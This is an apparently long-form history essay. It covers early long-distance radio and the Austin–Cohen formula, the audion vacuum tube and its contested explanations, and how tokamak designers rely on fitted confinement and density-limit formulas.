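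The operators observed effects that no one could explain. Signals faded or stopped in the morning and evening, when daylight covered only part of the ocean. Clifden's transmitter sent out two waves at once, and the longer one usually carried the messages. But for about an hour, starting about three hours after sunset at Clifden, only the shorter wave came through strongly. This happened so regularly that the operators retuned their receivers every day.

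The Cunard liner *Caronia*, off Sicily with a half-kilowatt set, could not reach the Italian stations but exchanged messages easily with England and Holland, more than 1,000 miles away beyond the Alps. The waves could have passed over the nearer stations and come down farther away, but this is hard to explain if they travelled along the ground. Marconi described the case in his Nobel lecture but offered no explanation. By then he had already changed his explanation of the daylight effect. At first he thought that sunlight discharged the transmitting aerial, and later that electrons from the sun absorbed the waves.

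By Belrose's figures, Marconi's wavelength grew from about 350 metres in 1901 to 1,100 in October 1902, 3,700 in 1905 and 6,700 by late 1907. He kept building bigger aerials to get more range, and a bigger aerial naturally gives a longer wave, so he reached these wavelengths without comparing different ones systematically.

In 1907 Reginald Fessenden, a Canadian-born inventor working in Massachusetts, compared wavelengths by sending signals to the West Indies. He found that the atmosphere absorbed 1,500-metre waves much more than 3,750-metre ones, which got through in daytime. Belrose notes that Marconi changed his wavelength soon after Fessenden published this. But Marconi had received weak daytime signals on 3,700 metres in 1905, so Fessenden's results may not have prompted the change.

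### The Navy's measurements

An early attempt to predict range had already failed. The British experimenters Duddell and Taylor measured the current in a receiving aerial at distances up to about 60 miles, and found that doubling the distance halved the current. Austin (1913), in *Radiated and Received Energy in Radiotelegraphy*, recalls the hope that, by the Duddell–Taylor law, ten kilowatts and 400-foot aerials would be enough for 3,000 miles by day, since two kilowatts were enough for 300. When engineers tried it, they got through only on exceptionally good nights, even with two or three times the calculated power.

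Louis Austin, who worked at the US Navy's radio laboratory, wanted a law that would hold at sea over long distances. In 1909 and 1910 the Navy sent two cruisers, the *Birmingham* and the *Salem*, out from Fessenden's station at Brant Rock, and measured the received current as they went. The station used two wavelengths, 1,000 metres and 3,750 metres. Austin fitted the results with an equation that engineers came to call the Austin–Cohen formula:

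*I*<sub>R</sub> = 4.25 × (*I*<sub>S</sub> *h*₁*h*₂ / *λd*) × exp(−0.0015 *d*/√*λ*)

Here *I*<sub>S</sub> is the current in the sending aerial and *I*<sub>R</sub> the current in the receiving one, in amperes. The heights of the two aerials are *h*₁ and *h*₂, the wavelength is *λ* and the distance is *d*, all in kilometres. The first part has the same form as Hertz's theory and describes how waves weaken as they spread out. The exponential is fitted and represents all other losses along the way. At 1,850 kilometres, Austin found that a 1,000-metre wave produced one seventeenth of the current that spreading alone would have left.

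The formula applied only to daytime signals over salt water. Signals at night were usually stronger, but Austin called them "freakish and irregular" and left them out. Leaving them out was reasonable for an engineer who needed to promise a dependable range, but it meant the formula did not cover the signals that travelled farthest.

Austin got a chance to test it in 1913, when the *Salem* sailed to Gibraltar while the Navy's new station at Arlington, Virginia, transmitted on 3,800 metres. By then he could also compare it with diffraction theory. The theorists' decay factor was exp(−0.0019 *d*/*λ*<sup>1/3</sup>), which looks much like his own. The received currents, in millionths of an ampere, come from Austin, in *Quantitative Experiments in Radiotelegraphic Transmission*:

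| Distance | Diffraction theory | Austin's decay factor | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 925 km | 128 | 195 | 225 |
| 1,850 km | 20.7 | 47.6 | 59 |
| 2,780 km | 4.42 | 15.3 | 19 |
| 3,700 km | 1.07 | 5.65 | 5.0 |

At the longest distances, diffraction theory gives barely a fifth of the measured current. Austin gave weight only to readings beyond about 2,200 kilometres, because signals often varied by more than two to one from day to day. This variation explains how a German theorist could match the earlier, shorter-range data to diffraction. Readings on the voyage home were considerably lower, which Austin attributed partly to tired operators and less careful work. Even so, his formula held up well when extrapolated to about twice the distance of the original measurements.

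### The wavelengths that looked worthless

Extrapolating to other wavelengths was a different matter. At 3,000 kilometres the exponent is −4.5 divided by the square root of the wavelength in kilometres, which gives:

| Wavelength | Decay factor at 3,000 km | Measured in 1909–10? |
|---|---|---|
| 3,750 m | 0.098 | yes |
| 1,000 m | 0.011 | yes |
| 200 m | 0.00004 | no |
| 100 m | 0.0000007 | no |

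Short waves recover some of this loss, because the first part of the formula has the wavelength in the denominator. With the same aerials and sending current, this gives the 100-metre wave a 37.5-fold advantage over the 3,750-metre one, but it still arrives with a current about 4,000 times weaker. Austin took the loudness of a signal to vary as the square of the current, so the 100-metre signal would be about 16 million times fainter. By this formula, a transatlantic station using 100-metre waves would be impractical. Austin advised using long waves for great distances over the sea and short waves only for short distances.

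His advice agreed with Marconi's and Fessenden's experience, and governments and companies wanted the long waves for themselves. According to Reinisch's review of *Probing the Sky with Radio Waves*, Chen-Pang Yeang's history of the subject, US regulations confined amateurs to waves shorter than 200 metres, which experts considered useless. The amateurs found that at some times of day short waves carried farther than long ones, and in the early 1920s they used them to send signals across the Atlantic with small aerials and very little power. Their national society, the American Radio Relay League, also worked with the National Bureau of Standards to record how signals faded over long distances. The amateurs' results drew Marconi back to short waves, and according to Belrose this was the first time he studied different wavelengths systematically.

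The formula failed because absorption does not keep rising as waves get shorter. By day, the lowest part of the ionosphere, the electrically conducting upper atmosphere, absorbs a middle range of wavelengths most strongly. Much shorter waves lose less on their way through, and higher layers can bend them back to the ground. Austin had measured at 1,000 and 3,750 metres, where the shorter wave does worse, and the square root in his formula extended that trend towards 100 metres, where it no longer applies. He could not have seen the trend reverse with only two wavelengths, and the shortest wave in his next set of tests was 750 metres.

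Someone could have suspected this earlier from the results at night. In 1902 Marconi received 300-metre waves across the Alps and the Pyrenees with little loss of range after dark, and the operators at Clifden listened to their shorter wave every evening. But the formula excluded these irregular results.

The Austin–Cohen formula was therefore reliable for planning long-wave service in daylight, but it was a very poor guide to which wavelengths were worth trying. Fusion researchers risk the same kind of error when they apply their scaling laws to machines larger than any they have built.

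### Watson's theory and the direct tests

The formula was more useful for physics than for choosing a wavelength. It gave theorists numbers to match, and in 1918 the mathematician George Watson showed that diffraction alone could not account for the observations. The following year he modelled the Earth as surrounded by a uniform conducting shell, with the waves travelling between the two. In this model the waves lose energy in the shell, and the loss depends on the square root of the wavelength, as in Austin's formula. With a suitable height and conductivity for the shell, the model could reproduce Austin's results.

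Watson's theory gave a mechanism for the fitted formula, but he had chosen the properties of the shell to suit the formula and had no separate measurement of them. Like the formula, his theory wrongly predicted that short waves would die away quickly, and the amateurs' signals across the Atlantic contradicted both. Anduaga (2021), in *The formation of ionospheric physics*, calls Watson's attempt "in vain," though he adds that it prepared the way for the reflection theories of the 1920s. Watson was right that a layer guides the waves, but he modeled it as a uniform shell. The real layer has several levels, which affect short waves differently from long ones.

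Physicists then looked for the layer directly. In 1924 Edward Appleton, a British physicist, used the fact that a receiver at a moderate distance gets two versions of the same signal, one along the ground and one from above. The two strengthen or weaken each other, like the direct and reflected waves in Hertz's lecture room. Appleton had the transmitter's frequency changed slowly, which made the signal rise and fall. If the path from above is longer by a distance *D*, a change in frequency of Δ*f* produces

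number of rises and falls = *D* × Δ*f* / *c*

where *c* is the speed of light. Five of them during a change of 10,000 cycles a second, for example, would mean an extra path of 150 kilometres. From this and the distance between the stations, he could work out the height of the layer.

In 1925 Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve, at the Carnegie Institution of Washington, measured the height of the reflecting layer more directly by sending short radio pulses and timing the echoes. A layer 100 kilometres overhead returns an echo after two thirds of a millisecond. Their method and Appleton's both measured the height without assuming how signals weaken with distance, so they could test the reflection theory in a way that another fit to Austin's data could not. Appleton later found a second reflecting layer above the first.

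### The cost of not knowing

The main loss was the delay in using short waves. In the meantime, companies spent heavily on long-wave stations. Clifden and Glace Bay used 100 to 300 kilowatts each, and each had a capacitor made of steel plates that hung from floor to ceiling and filled the wings of a building. The lack of an explanation also made the service less dependable, because operators could learn the daily pattern at their own station but could not predict it for a new one.

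The missing explanation caused only part of the delay. Short-wave radio also needed good vacuum tubes, which engineers did not have until the 1910s. And a partial explanation would not have helped much. Kennelly and Heaviside correctly proposed a reflecting layer in 1902, but their proposal did not establish which waves the layer would return, and Watson's model of a reflecting shell favoured long waves as strongly as the Navy's formula did. The surest way to find out which waves would return was an inexpensive trial at 100 metres, and the amateurs ran it because short waves were all they had been left.

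Waiting for the explanation would have been far worse. If Marconi had waited for proof that the layer existed, the transatlantic service would have started around 1925 instead of 1907. The proof would probably have come later too, because Austin needed a powerful station and ships that could listen to it, and most of the facts that ruled out the simpler theories came from people who were already using radio. In *Probing the Sky with Radio Waves*, Yeang (2013) describes theorists puzzling for nearly twenty years over a phenomenon that engineers were using the whole time.

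Once physicists could measure the ionosphere, they could map it and forecast radio conditions, which decades of operating experience had not made possible. The Bureau of Standards published its first maps in 1939, and from 1942 a government laboratory sent the American military forecasts every three months.

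## The audion, a device that worked under a wrong explanation

Short-wave radio depended on vacuum tubes descended from the audion, which the American inventor Lee de Forest built in late 1906. De Forest's rough explanation of why it worked was wrong, and for about six years people used it mainly as an unreliable detector, although it could also amplify signals and generate radio waves.

The audion looked like a small light bulb with extra pieces of metal inside. One battery heats the filament, a thin wire, until electrons escape from its surface. A second battery gives the plate, a piece of metal a few millimetres away, a positive charge that pulls the electrons across the gap. Electrons can flow only in this direction, because the cold plate gives off none. The grid, a zigzag of wire with room for electrons to pass, sits between the filament and the plate. A small negative voltage on the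 grid turns many electrons back, and a positive one lets more through.

Changing the grid's voltage takes hardly any energy, and the plate battery supplies the current that the grid controls. A weak signal on the grid can therefore produce a much stronger copy of itself at the plate. Marconi's coherer also let a weak signal control a battery's current, but only by switching it on. The audion varies the current continuously, so it can amplify speech as well as Morse code.

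### The Edison effect and Fleming's valve

The filament and plate came from electric lighting. Thomas Edison's early lamps blackened on the inside, and his assistants put a metal plate in some bulbs to catch the carbon. In October 1883 one assistant connected a meter between the plate and the filament and found a current crossing the vacuum. Engineers came to call this the Edison effect. The current was strong when they connected the plate to the positive end of the filament, but when they connected it to the negative end, a weak current seemed to flow in reverse, and no one could explain why.

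John Ambrose Fleming studied the effect in 1889 as adviser to a lamp company, which could make him bulbs with an unusually good vacuum. According to Hong, the reverse current in those bulbs was no more than 0.0001 milliamperes, compared with several milliamperes in the other direction. Leftover gas had caused the puzzle. Fleming concluded that the gap conducted in only one direction, though he thought that charged particles of carbon carried the current.

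He found no use for this until 1904. Marconi's company had let his contract lapse, and he hoped to win it back with an invention. The weak currents in radio circuits reverse direction many thousands of times a second, and he wanted to measure them with an ordinary meter, which responds only to current in one direction. A chemical device made for power circuits failed at such high frequencies, so he tried one of his old bulbs. It let the current through one way and blocked it the other, like a valve in a water pipe, and the meter moved.

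Fleming later described the valve as a planned product of his research, saying during a patent fight that he had been looking for a better detector. But Hong finds that Fleming's 1904 patent application is mostly about measurement. The valve was a poor measuring instrument because its current was not proportional to the voltage. Marconi made it a good receiver by replacing the meter with a telephone earpiece. Fleming's research had given him an effect he could return to after fifteen years, but he misjudged its use. The valve also could not amplify.

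### From a gas flame to the grid

De Forest's work on the audion began with a mistake. One night in 1900 he noticed that the gas light in his room dimmed whenever he ran a spark coil, and for several days he believed he had found a new detector of radio waves. But when he shut the coil in a closet, the light no longer dimmed, which showed that the flame had been responding to the sound of the spark. *The Audion* (De Forest, 1907), the printed text of a talk he gave in October 1906, describes the episode.

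By then he was convinced that hot gas should respond to radio waves too. He added salts to a flame to make it conduct, put two platinum electrodes in it and, using an earpiece, heard a faint response to real radio waves. But the slightest draught disturbed the flame, and an electric arc, which he tried next, was too noisy. So he turned to the thin gas inside a lamp bulb, where a glowing filament could heat it.

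De Forest had a doctorate from Yale, and he filled his talk with the physics of the day. He thought that the hot filament broke the surrounding gas into charged particles, or ions, and that a radio wave disturbed their motion. He tried several versions of this idea and admitted, "I have arrived as yet at no completely satisfactory theory," but he had no doubt that the gas was essential.

The tube in his talk had no grid. That summer he had wrapped a bulb in a metal sheath, apparently so that the signal could act on the gas from outside. In October he moved the sheath inside the bulb, where it served as a second plate. In late November he put the second plate between the filament and the first plate, and soon replaced it with a zigzag wire.

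*Of Thinkers and Tinkerers* (Fernández and Campbell, 2019) treats the grid as a model case of invention by tinkering, in which de Forest succeeded despite his ignorance of the physics. This is right about the grid itself, since Fleming understood his valve better than de Forest understood the audion, yet did not add a grid. But the paper also says that people realized immediately that the tube could amplify, and Hong's evidence contradicts this. De Forest hoped for amplification and mentioned it in a patent application the day before his talk, but his tubes barely amplified.

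### Six years as a detector

The audion sold badly. It cost five dollars or more, the filament soon burned out, and it was only a little more sensitive than a cheap crystal detector. De Forest's supplier made between 200 and 600 a year. In 1908 his assistant called it "quite unreliable." When federal prosecutors charged de Forest and his associates with stock fraud in 1912, they described the audion as worthless.

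Much of the unreliability came from the gas. Fast electrons knock other electrons off gas molecules and leave positive ions behind, and the number of ions depends on the pressure, the voltage and the temperature. Two bulbs with slightly different amounts of gas could therefore behave quite differently. De Forest saw that a trace of impurity had large effects, but he concluded that he should control the gas rather than remove it. He coated filaments with alkali metals, introduced vapours, tried radioactive compounds and held magnets to the bulb.

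In this case a wrong theory was probably worse than none. Someone working purely by trial has no reason to rule out any change that is easy to make. Marconi had no theory of the coherer, and he pumped the air out of it. De Forest, working from a narrow base of knowledge, believed that the gas in the audion carried the current, so he had good reason not to pump it out, which was the change that would have helped most.

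He was not alone in this belief. In *The Pure Electron Discharge*, Langmuir (1915) reviewed earlier work on currents from hot metals and found that most researchers had thought such currents impossible in a pure vacuum. De Forest's mistake was close to the expert opinion of his time, so reading more physics might not have corrected it.

The wrong explanation was only one cause of the delay, since de Forest's company also went bankrupt in 1911. Other people found new uses for the same tube without a better theory. In November 1911 Fritz Lowenstein, an engineer working on radio control of torpedoes, used an audion to amplify speech on a telephone line. He knew that telephone engineers amplified signals with mercury-vapour lamps and guessed that the audion might behave similarly. By early 1912 he had also made it generate waves, and used them to send a voice between two laboratories in the same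 building. The mercury lamp is a gas device, so believing that the audion depended on gas did not prevent anyone from finding amplification. That belief did more harm by discouraging people from making the tube reliable.

De Forest got good amplification himself in August 1912, by feeding the output of one audion into another. The arrangement also howled, because the tubes were generating a steady oscillation. Radio engineers badly wanted a cheap source of steady waves, since the bursts from a spark could not carry a voice. But de Forest was trying to build a telephone amplifier, so he treated the howl as a fault and tried to get rid of it.

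### Armstrong's curve

Edwin Howard Armstrong, an undergraduate at Columbia University, heard a similar noise in September 1912 and investigated it. He later complained that the few writers on the audion "spoke learnedly of 'gas ionization'" and that people knew the tube only as a detector. He published his own account in 1914.

In *Operating Features of the Audion*, Armstrong (1914) first changed the grid's voltage in steps from −10 to +10 volts and recorded the plate current at each step. The current rose with the grid voltage, steeply in the middle of the range and more gently towards each end, so the graph was a slanted line with a bend at the bottom and another at the top.

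To find out why, Armstrong used a tube with a plate on each side of the filament but a grid on only one side. Under similar conditions, considerably less current reached the plate behind the grid. He reasoned that electrons landed on the grid and could not easily leave, so the grid became negative and repelled the electrons that followed. A positive voltage from outside cancelled some of this charge and let more current through. His explanation did not require gas.

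Amplification follows from the curve. If the operator sets the grid voltage to the middle of the steep part, a small alternating voltage added to it makes the plate current rise and fall in step.

Detection is harder to explain. An earpiece responds too slowly to follow a radio wave, so if the current rises and falls equally, the changes average to zero. Armstrong described two solutions. In one, the operator sets the grid voltage at the lower bend of the curve, where a positive swing raises the current more than a negative swing lowers it. Each burst of waves then produces a net increase in current, which the earpiece can reproduce.

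The other way uses a capacitor in the wire leading to the grid. The filament and grid act as a Fleming valve. Electrons collect on the grid during each burst, the growing negative charge reduces the plate current, and the charge leaks away before the next burst. The listener hears one dip in current per burst. The audion then combines a valve and an amplifier in one bulb, which is why it could outperform Fleming's valve.

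Armstrong (1915), in *Some Recent Developments in the Audion Receiver*, used the same curve to explain feedback. The plate circuit contains a strengthened copy of the incoming wave, which ordinary receivers wasted. Armstrong placed a coil in the plate circuit next to one in the grid circuit, so that some of the strengthened wave returned to the grid and went through the tube again. If the tube multiplies a signal by *A* and the coils return a fraction *b* of the output, then

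total amplification = *A* / (1 − *Ab*)

If the tube alone amplifies a signal 5 times and the coils return 19 percent of the output, the total amplification is 100 times. At 20 percent the denominator reaches zero, and the circuit generates steady waves without any incoming signal, powered by the plate battery. A receiver set for the greatest amplification is therefore always close to oscillating, which is why de Forest could not get rid of the howl in his circuit.

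With a single tube, Armstrong's group at Columbia heard high-power stations in Germany and Honolulu by day and by night.

De Forest replied in print that bulbs differed "to an astonishing degree," so a law for one might not hold for another. He had often seen a positive charge on the grid reduce the current, although according to Armstrong's curve it should have risen. Armstrong answered that both effects came from gas. Positive ions could charge the grid to, say, +3 volts. Someone who then connected a battery of one or two volts would lower the grid's voltage while thinking he was making it more positive.

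De Forest's one fair complaint was that Armstrong had measured tubes with nearly all the gas removed, unlike the audions on sale. But Armstrong could explain why the gassy tubes behaved erratically, and his feedback circuits worked with them too. He reported using an ordinary audion to amplify weak signals by a factor of about 100.

### Theory, pumps or money

Armstrong's tubes were so empty because he had followed the methods of Irving Langmuir, a physicist at General Electric. Langmuir had found that even traces of gas greatly changed a tube's behaviour. Once he removed the gas, the irregularities that engineers had thought inherent in such tubes disappeared, according to IEEE Cincinnati's *January 2009* (2009).

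Engineers could then calculate the current before building a tube. Electrons crossing a vacuum repel those behind them, so the crowd in the gap limits the flow. Notes in *The Thermionic Vacuum Tube and Its Applications* trace the theory to papers by C. D. Child in 1911 and Langmuir in 1913. For a flat hot surface facing a flat plate, it gives

current per square centimetre = 2.33 × 10<sup>−6</sup> × *V*<sup>3/2</sup> / *d*²

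in amperes, where *V* is the plate voltage and *d* the gap in centimetres. With 100 volts across half a centimetre, each square centimetre carries about 9 milliamperes. Making the filament hotter changes nothing once it gives off enough electrons. In a gassy tube the positive ions partly cancel the crowding, by an amount that no one could predict.

Lowenstein and de Forest both amplified with the audion before anyone had published a good explanation of it, so the dates don't support crediting theory with its use as an amplifier. Armstrong started by trying to find out how the tube worked, but he recalled that he built his apparatus in a few hours and needed months to understand it. His curve was a record of what the tube did, and an engineer could have designed amplifiers from it without knowing about electrons.

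Money clearly mattered to the audion's development, since the telephone company AT&T had promised a line from New York to California by 1915 and needed an amplifier for it. De Forest brought the audion to New York in October 1912, and AT&T soon bought the rights. By November Harold Arnold, a physicist at AT&T's manufacturing arm, had come up with the high-vacuum tube ahead of Langmuir, as the U.S. Supreme Court later accepted.

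The U.S. Supreme Court gave some support to those who credit the pumps when it cancelled Langmuir's patent in *DeForest Radio Co. v. General Electric Co.* (1931). It did so partly because his tube differed from earlier ones only in its higher vacuum, which the judges did not regard as an invention. But they were deciding whether the tube deserved a patent, and a step that was too obvious to patent in 1912 could still have escaped people in 1906.

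Better pumps made very high vacuums possible, and AT&T's need for an amplifier helps explain why the work went so fast. But a laboratory with the same pumps and budget that accepted de Forest's theory would have had little reason to remove the gas. Lamp makers could already produce a good vacuum in 1889, when Fleming used one to get rid of his reverse current. AT&T's engineers had shown no interest in Lowenstein's amplifier, so money did not guarantee that they would recognize a useful tube. Arnold needed only weeks, which suggests that he already suspected the gas was the problem.

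## How tokamaks are designed from fitted formulas

Langmuir's law let engineers calculate the current in a vacuum tube before they built it, but tokamak designers have no comparable law for the confinement time. In *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation*, Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues (2026) write that the field still lacks a widely accepted theory, derived from basic physics, of how a whole plasma loses heat.

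The main obstacle is turbulence. A tokamak plasma is more than 100 million degrees in the middle and far cooler at the edge, and this steep drop drives swirls that carry heat outward. The swirls are small because the plasma's particles spiral tightly around the magnetic field lines, and many swirls are only a few times wider than these spirals. In SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, the spirals of the fuel nuclei should have a radius of about 1.5 millimetres, in a plasma more than a metre across. A full simulation therefore has to follow millimetre-sized swirls, which change within microseconds, in a plasma that takes seconds to settle. The swirls also create flows that tear other swirls apart, so physicists can't calculate each one's effect separately and add them up.

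Designers fit a formula for confinement time to measurements from past machines. They assume that confinement time is proportional to a product of a few engineering quantities, each raised to a fixed power. Taking logarithms makes the formula linear, so they can estimate the powers from the data with an ordinary linear fit.

### The formula and ITER

The most widely used fit is IPB98(y,2), published in 1998 and 1999 as part of the physics studies for ITER, an international tokamak now under construction in southern France. Creely, Greenwald and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the SPARC tokamak*, give it as

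*τ* = 0.0562 × *I*<sup>0.93</sup> *B*<sup>0.15</sup> *n*<sup>0.41</sup> *P*<sup>−0.69</sup> *R*<sup>1.97</sup> *κ*<sup>0.78</sup> *ε*<sup>0.58</sup> *M*<sup>0.19</sup>

where *τ* is the confinement time in seconds. The table defines the other symbols and works out each factor for ITER's usual reference case.

| Quantity | ITER's value | Exponent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I*, plasma current (millions of amperes) | 15 | 0.93 | 12.4 |
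| *B*, magnetic field at the plasma's centre (tesla) | 5.3 | 0.15 | 1.28 |
| *n*, electron density (10<sup>19</sup> per cubic metre) | 10.3 | 0.41 | 2.60 |
| *P*, heat carried out by the plasma (megawatts) | 87 | −0.69 | 0.046 |
| *R*, radius of the ring (metres) | 6.2 | 1.97 | 36.4 |
| *κ*, elongation, or how tall the cross-section is for its width | 1.7 | 0.78 | 1.51 |
| *ε*, half-width of the plasma divided by *R* | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
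| *M*, average mass of the fuel nuclei (hydrogen = 1) | 2.5 | 0.19 | 1.19 |

Multiplying the factors together, and then by 0.0562, gives 3.6 seconds.

Confinement time depends most on the plasma's size and current. More heating shortens it, because a hotter plasma is more turbulent. Doubling the heating power cuts the confinement time by 38 percent, so the plasma stores only 24 percent more energy.

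Three and a half seconds is far longer than any confinement time in the international database behind such formulas, where times run from milliseconds to 1.2 seconds, according to *Elevating zero dimensional global scaling predictions to self-consistent theory-based simulations* (2023). ITER's current would also be about three times the 5.1 million amperes that the Joint European Torus (JET) could carry after its upgrade in the 1990s. *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* puts the statistical uncertainty at 14 percent for one standard deviation and 28 percent for a 95 percent range. But these figures assume that ITER will follow the same power law as the smaller machines, the assumption most in doubt.

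### What the refits changed

Researchers have since added hundreds of measurements to the database. *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database*, by Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues, includes data taken at JET and the German tokamak ASDEX Upgrade after both had replaced their carbon walls with metal ones. A reactor will probably need metal walls, since carbon erodes and traps tritium.

In the new fit, the exponent for the radius fell from 1.97 to 1.19, so doubling the radius would multiply the confinement time by about 2.3 instead of 3.9. The exponent for the current rose from 0.93 to 1.29, which offsets much of that loss in a machine with a current as large as ITER's. Verdoolaege (2023) predicts a confinement time of 2.90 ± 0.46 seconds for ITER, about a fifth below the old prediction.

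Such different exponents can fit similar data because larger tokamaks also tend to carry larger currents, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Austin's radio formula had a similar weakness, since it rested on only two wavelengths. Sips (2018) found that correlations of this kind made the full set of variables in IPB98(y,2) an overfit, meaning that some of the exponents reflected chance patterns in the data. Some of the data also affect the fit far more than the rest, and Hall and Verdoolaege traced the weak size dependence to one group of measurements. The fit with the weakest size dependence predicts a confinement time of 1.58 seconds for ITER, while one with a stronger dependence predicts 2.95 seconds. Hall and Verdoolaege found that ITER's planned conditions resemble those of the second fit. This is reassuring, but the prediction still depends on which past experiments count as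 similar.

Butt and colleagues tested how well formulas like these extrapolate. They put the tokamaks in the order in which they had started up, and used the data from the earlier machines to predict each new one. The typical error was smallest with only three variables (current, heating power and radius) and grew as they added more. Yet the nine-variable formula fits the existing data slightly better, accounting for 95.7 percent of the variation, against 93.5 percent. Their preferred formula is

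*τ* = 0.123 × *I*<sup>1.31</sup> *P*<sup>−0.49</sup> *R*<sup>1.05</sup>

with a further reduction of about 10 percent for metal walls. With the values in the table, it gives ITER about 2.9 seconds.

More flexible methods also have trouble extrapolating. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, trained neural networks on the database but held back measurements from its extremes. One type of network was very accurate under conditions like those in its training data but erratic on several of the extremes. It did better when the researchers kept an ordinary power law and trained the network to predict only the deviations from it.

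### An unexpected improvement

The largest improvement in tokamak performance came from a chance discovery that no fit to earlier data could have predicted. On February 4, 1982, Fritz Wagner, a physicist at Garching in West Germany, was heating the plasma in the ASDEX tokamak with beams of fast atoms when the plasma's confinement time doubled. "It wasn't predicted, it just happened," Wagner recalled in ITER's *How Fritz Wagner "discovered" the H-Mode*.

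A new kind of burst had also appeared at the plasma's edge. Some senior colleagues mistook the bursts for a familiar instability in the core and thought little of the result. Wagner, who was new to fusion, spent a weekend with the data and concluded that the improvement was real. According to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics (2022), where he worked, American colleagues said ASDEX was not measuring the plasma correctly, and Wagner convinced them only after hours of questioning at a meeting in Baltimore that September. Other tokamaks soon produced the same state.

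A tokamak plasma can be in its ordinary state, called the low-confinement mode, or in the high-confinement mode, or H-mode. In H-mode, turbulence nearly disappears from a thin layer at the plasma's edge, and the layer acts as insulation. Pressure rises steeply across this layer, forming a step called the pedestal, which raises the pressure in the rest of the plasma. The formula IPB98(y,2) describes only plasmas in H-mode. Without H-mode, ITER would have had to be twice as large and about twice as expensive.

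Physicists still do not know exactly why the turbulence disappears. Steep drops in temperature and pressure normally drive turbulence, but Wagner (2007), in *A quarter-century of H-mode studies*, points out that in H-mode it vanishes just as these drops become steeper. Most physicists think that an electric field at the edge makes neighbouring layers of plasma flow at different speeds, which tears the turbulent swirls apart, but it has been difficult to show how this process begins.

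Physicists at Garching reported in February 2026 that they had used basic physics to simulate the transition to H-mode for the first time. *When heat transport flips* (Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, 2026) describes how they raised the heating step by step and let the simulated plasma respond. After 32 milliseconds the flow of heat briefly reversed, and a pedestal formed within a tenth of a millisecond as one kind of turbulence replaced another. Simulating 50 milliseconds took a supercomputer a year. The simulation reproduced the effects seen in experiments, but its numbers did not match the measurements well enough to predict when a new machine would enter H-mode. Designers can use the Lausanne model to make that prediction.

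### The H factor and small reactors

Engineers use the H factor to compare a plasma with the formula. It is the measured confinement time divided by the predicted one, so a plasma with H = 0.8 loses its heat a fifth sooner than predicted. According to Butt and colleagues, the triple product grows with the square of H, so a design that assumes H = 1.5 instead of 1 has an expected triple product 2.25 times as large.

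The H factor was central to a dispute over whether small reactors can work. In 2015 Alan Costley and colleagues at Tokamak Energy claimed in a paper that a reactor's gain depends only weakly on its size. Tokamak Energy is a British company that describes its method as trial-and-error engineering, and its chief executive said that smaller, cheaper power plants might therefore be feasible. Steven Cowley, who then ran Britain's public fusion laboratory, rejected the paper because it assumed an H above 1.5. "The broad consensus is that it is difficult to achieve an H above 1," he told Cartwright for *An independent endeavour* (2016).

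Plasmas have exceeded an H of 1. *The effect of separatrix density and PFC material on H-mode confinement* (2024) lists measurements from an American tokamak, DIII-D, with H between 1.19 and 1.56. These plasmas had a second insulating layer, deeper inside than the one at the edge. An H of 1.5 is therefore possible, but reaching it in a special experiment is weak evidence that a reactor could hold it day after day.

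Tokamak Energy had another reason for hope. Its machines are spherical tokamaks, shaped more like a cored apple than a doughnut, and a formula fitted mostly to doughnut-shaped machines may not apply to them. In the company's ST40, confinement time at first rose roughly as the magnetic field to the power 2.3. If that had continued, doubling the field would have lengthened the confinement time almost fivefold, compared with 11 percent under IPB98(y,2). But Wang and colleagues report that the benefit nearly vanished above 0.8 tesla, well below the field a compact reactor would use, so Cowley's objection still looks sound. Someone may yet find a way to run a small reactor at H = 1.5, but a design that assumes it depends on an improvement that nobody can yet explain or reliably produce.

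### The density limit

Designers also use a fitted formula for how dense the plasma can be. Above a certain density, tokamak plasmas usually disrupt, which means that the operators suddenly lose control of them. The usual estimate is the Greenwald limit,

*n*<sub>G</sub> = *I* / (π*a*²)

with the density in units of 10<sup>20</sup> per cubic metre, the current *I* in millions of amperes and the plasma's half-width *a* in metres. ITER's half-width is 2 metres, so its limit is 15/(4π), or about 1.2. Its reference density is about 86 percent of that.

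The formula leaves out heating power, although many experiments have found that stronger heating raises the limit. Theorists have proposed that atoms knocked off the walls enter the plasma and radiate energy away, and that the plasma collapses when this radiation exceeds the heating. One such theory makes the limit proportional to (*IP*/*a*⁴)<sup>4/9</sup>, where *P* is the heating power, so doubling the heating raises the limit by 36 percent. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the density limit with ECRH-assisted Ohmic start-up on EAST*, say that this theory fits the measurements better than Greenwald's formula does.

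A newer theory concentrates on the delay between damage to the wall and its effect on the plasma. Suppose the plasma receives heating power *P* and radiates *R* of it. The rest, *P* − *R*, strikes the wall and knocks atoms loose, and these atoms determine the radiation a moment later:

next *R* = *α*(*P* − *R*)

*α* measures how much radiation each unit of power reaching the wall eventually causes, and it grows with the plasma's density. If *α* is 0.8, a disturbance shrinks by a fifth in each cycle and the radiation settles down, but if *α* is 1.2, it grows by a fifth each time until the plasma collapses. The limit is therefore the density at which *α* reaches 1 and the plasma radiates half its power.

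The theory also suggests that cooling the plasma next to the wall would raise the limit, because cooler particles hit the wall more gently and release fewer atoms, which lowers *α*. It predicts that with a wall of heavy metal such as tungsten, a cool enough edge removes this limit altogether. *Validation of the plasma-wall self-organization model for density limit* (2023) describes a first test on J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak. Adding gas and microwave heating at the start of each discharge raised the limit, but the plasma did not reach the region where the limit should disappear.

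Liu and colleagues tried the same method on EAST, a tokamak in Hefei with tungsten parts facing the plasma. EAST usually runs at 0.8 to 1.0 times the Greenwald limit, but they reached 1.3 to 1.65 times the limit. The plasma was cleaner and cooler near the wall, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports the mechanism better than the exact numbers. The researchers had to assume several quantities in the theory, including the share of loosened atoms that reach the main plasma. The wall also changed during the experiments. Between two discharges with the same settings and no microwave heating, the limit rose from 4.9 to 5.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> per cubic metre, a larger change than they got by turning the heating on. Although the results fall in the region where the theory predicts no limit, the discharges still collapsed as the density rose. EAST was carrying only 0.25 million amperes, a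 sixtieth of ITER's planned current.

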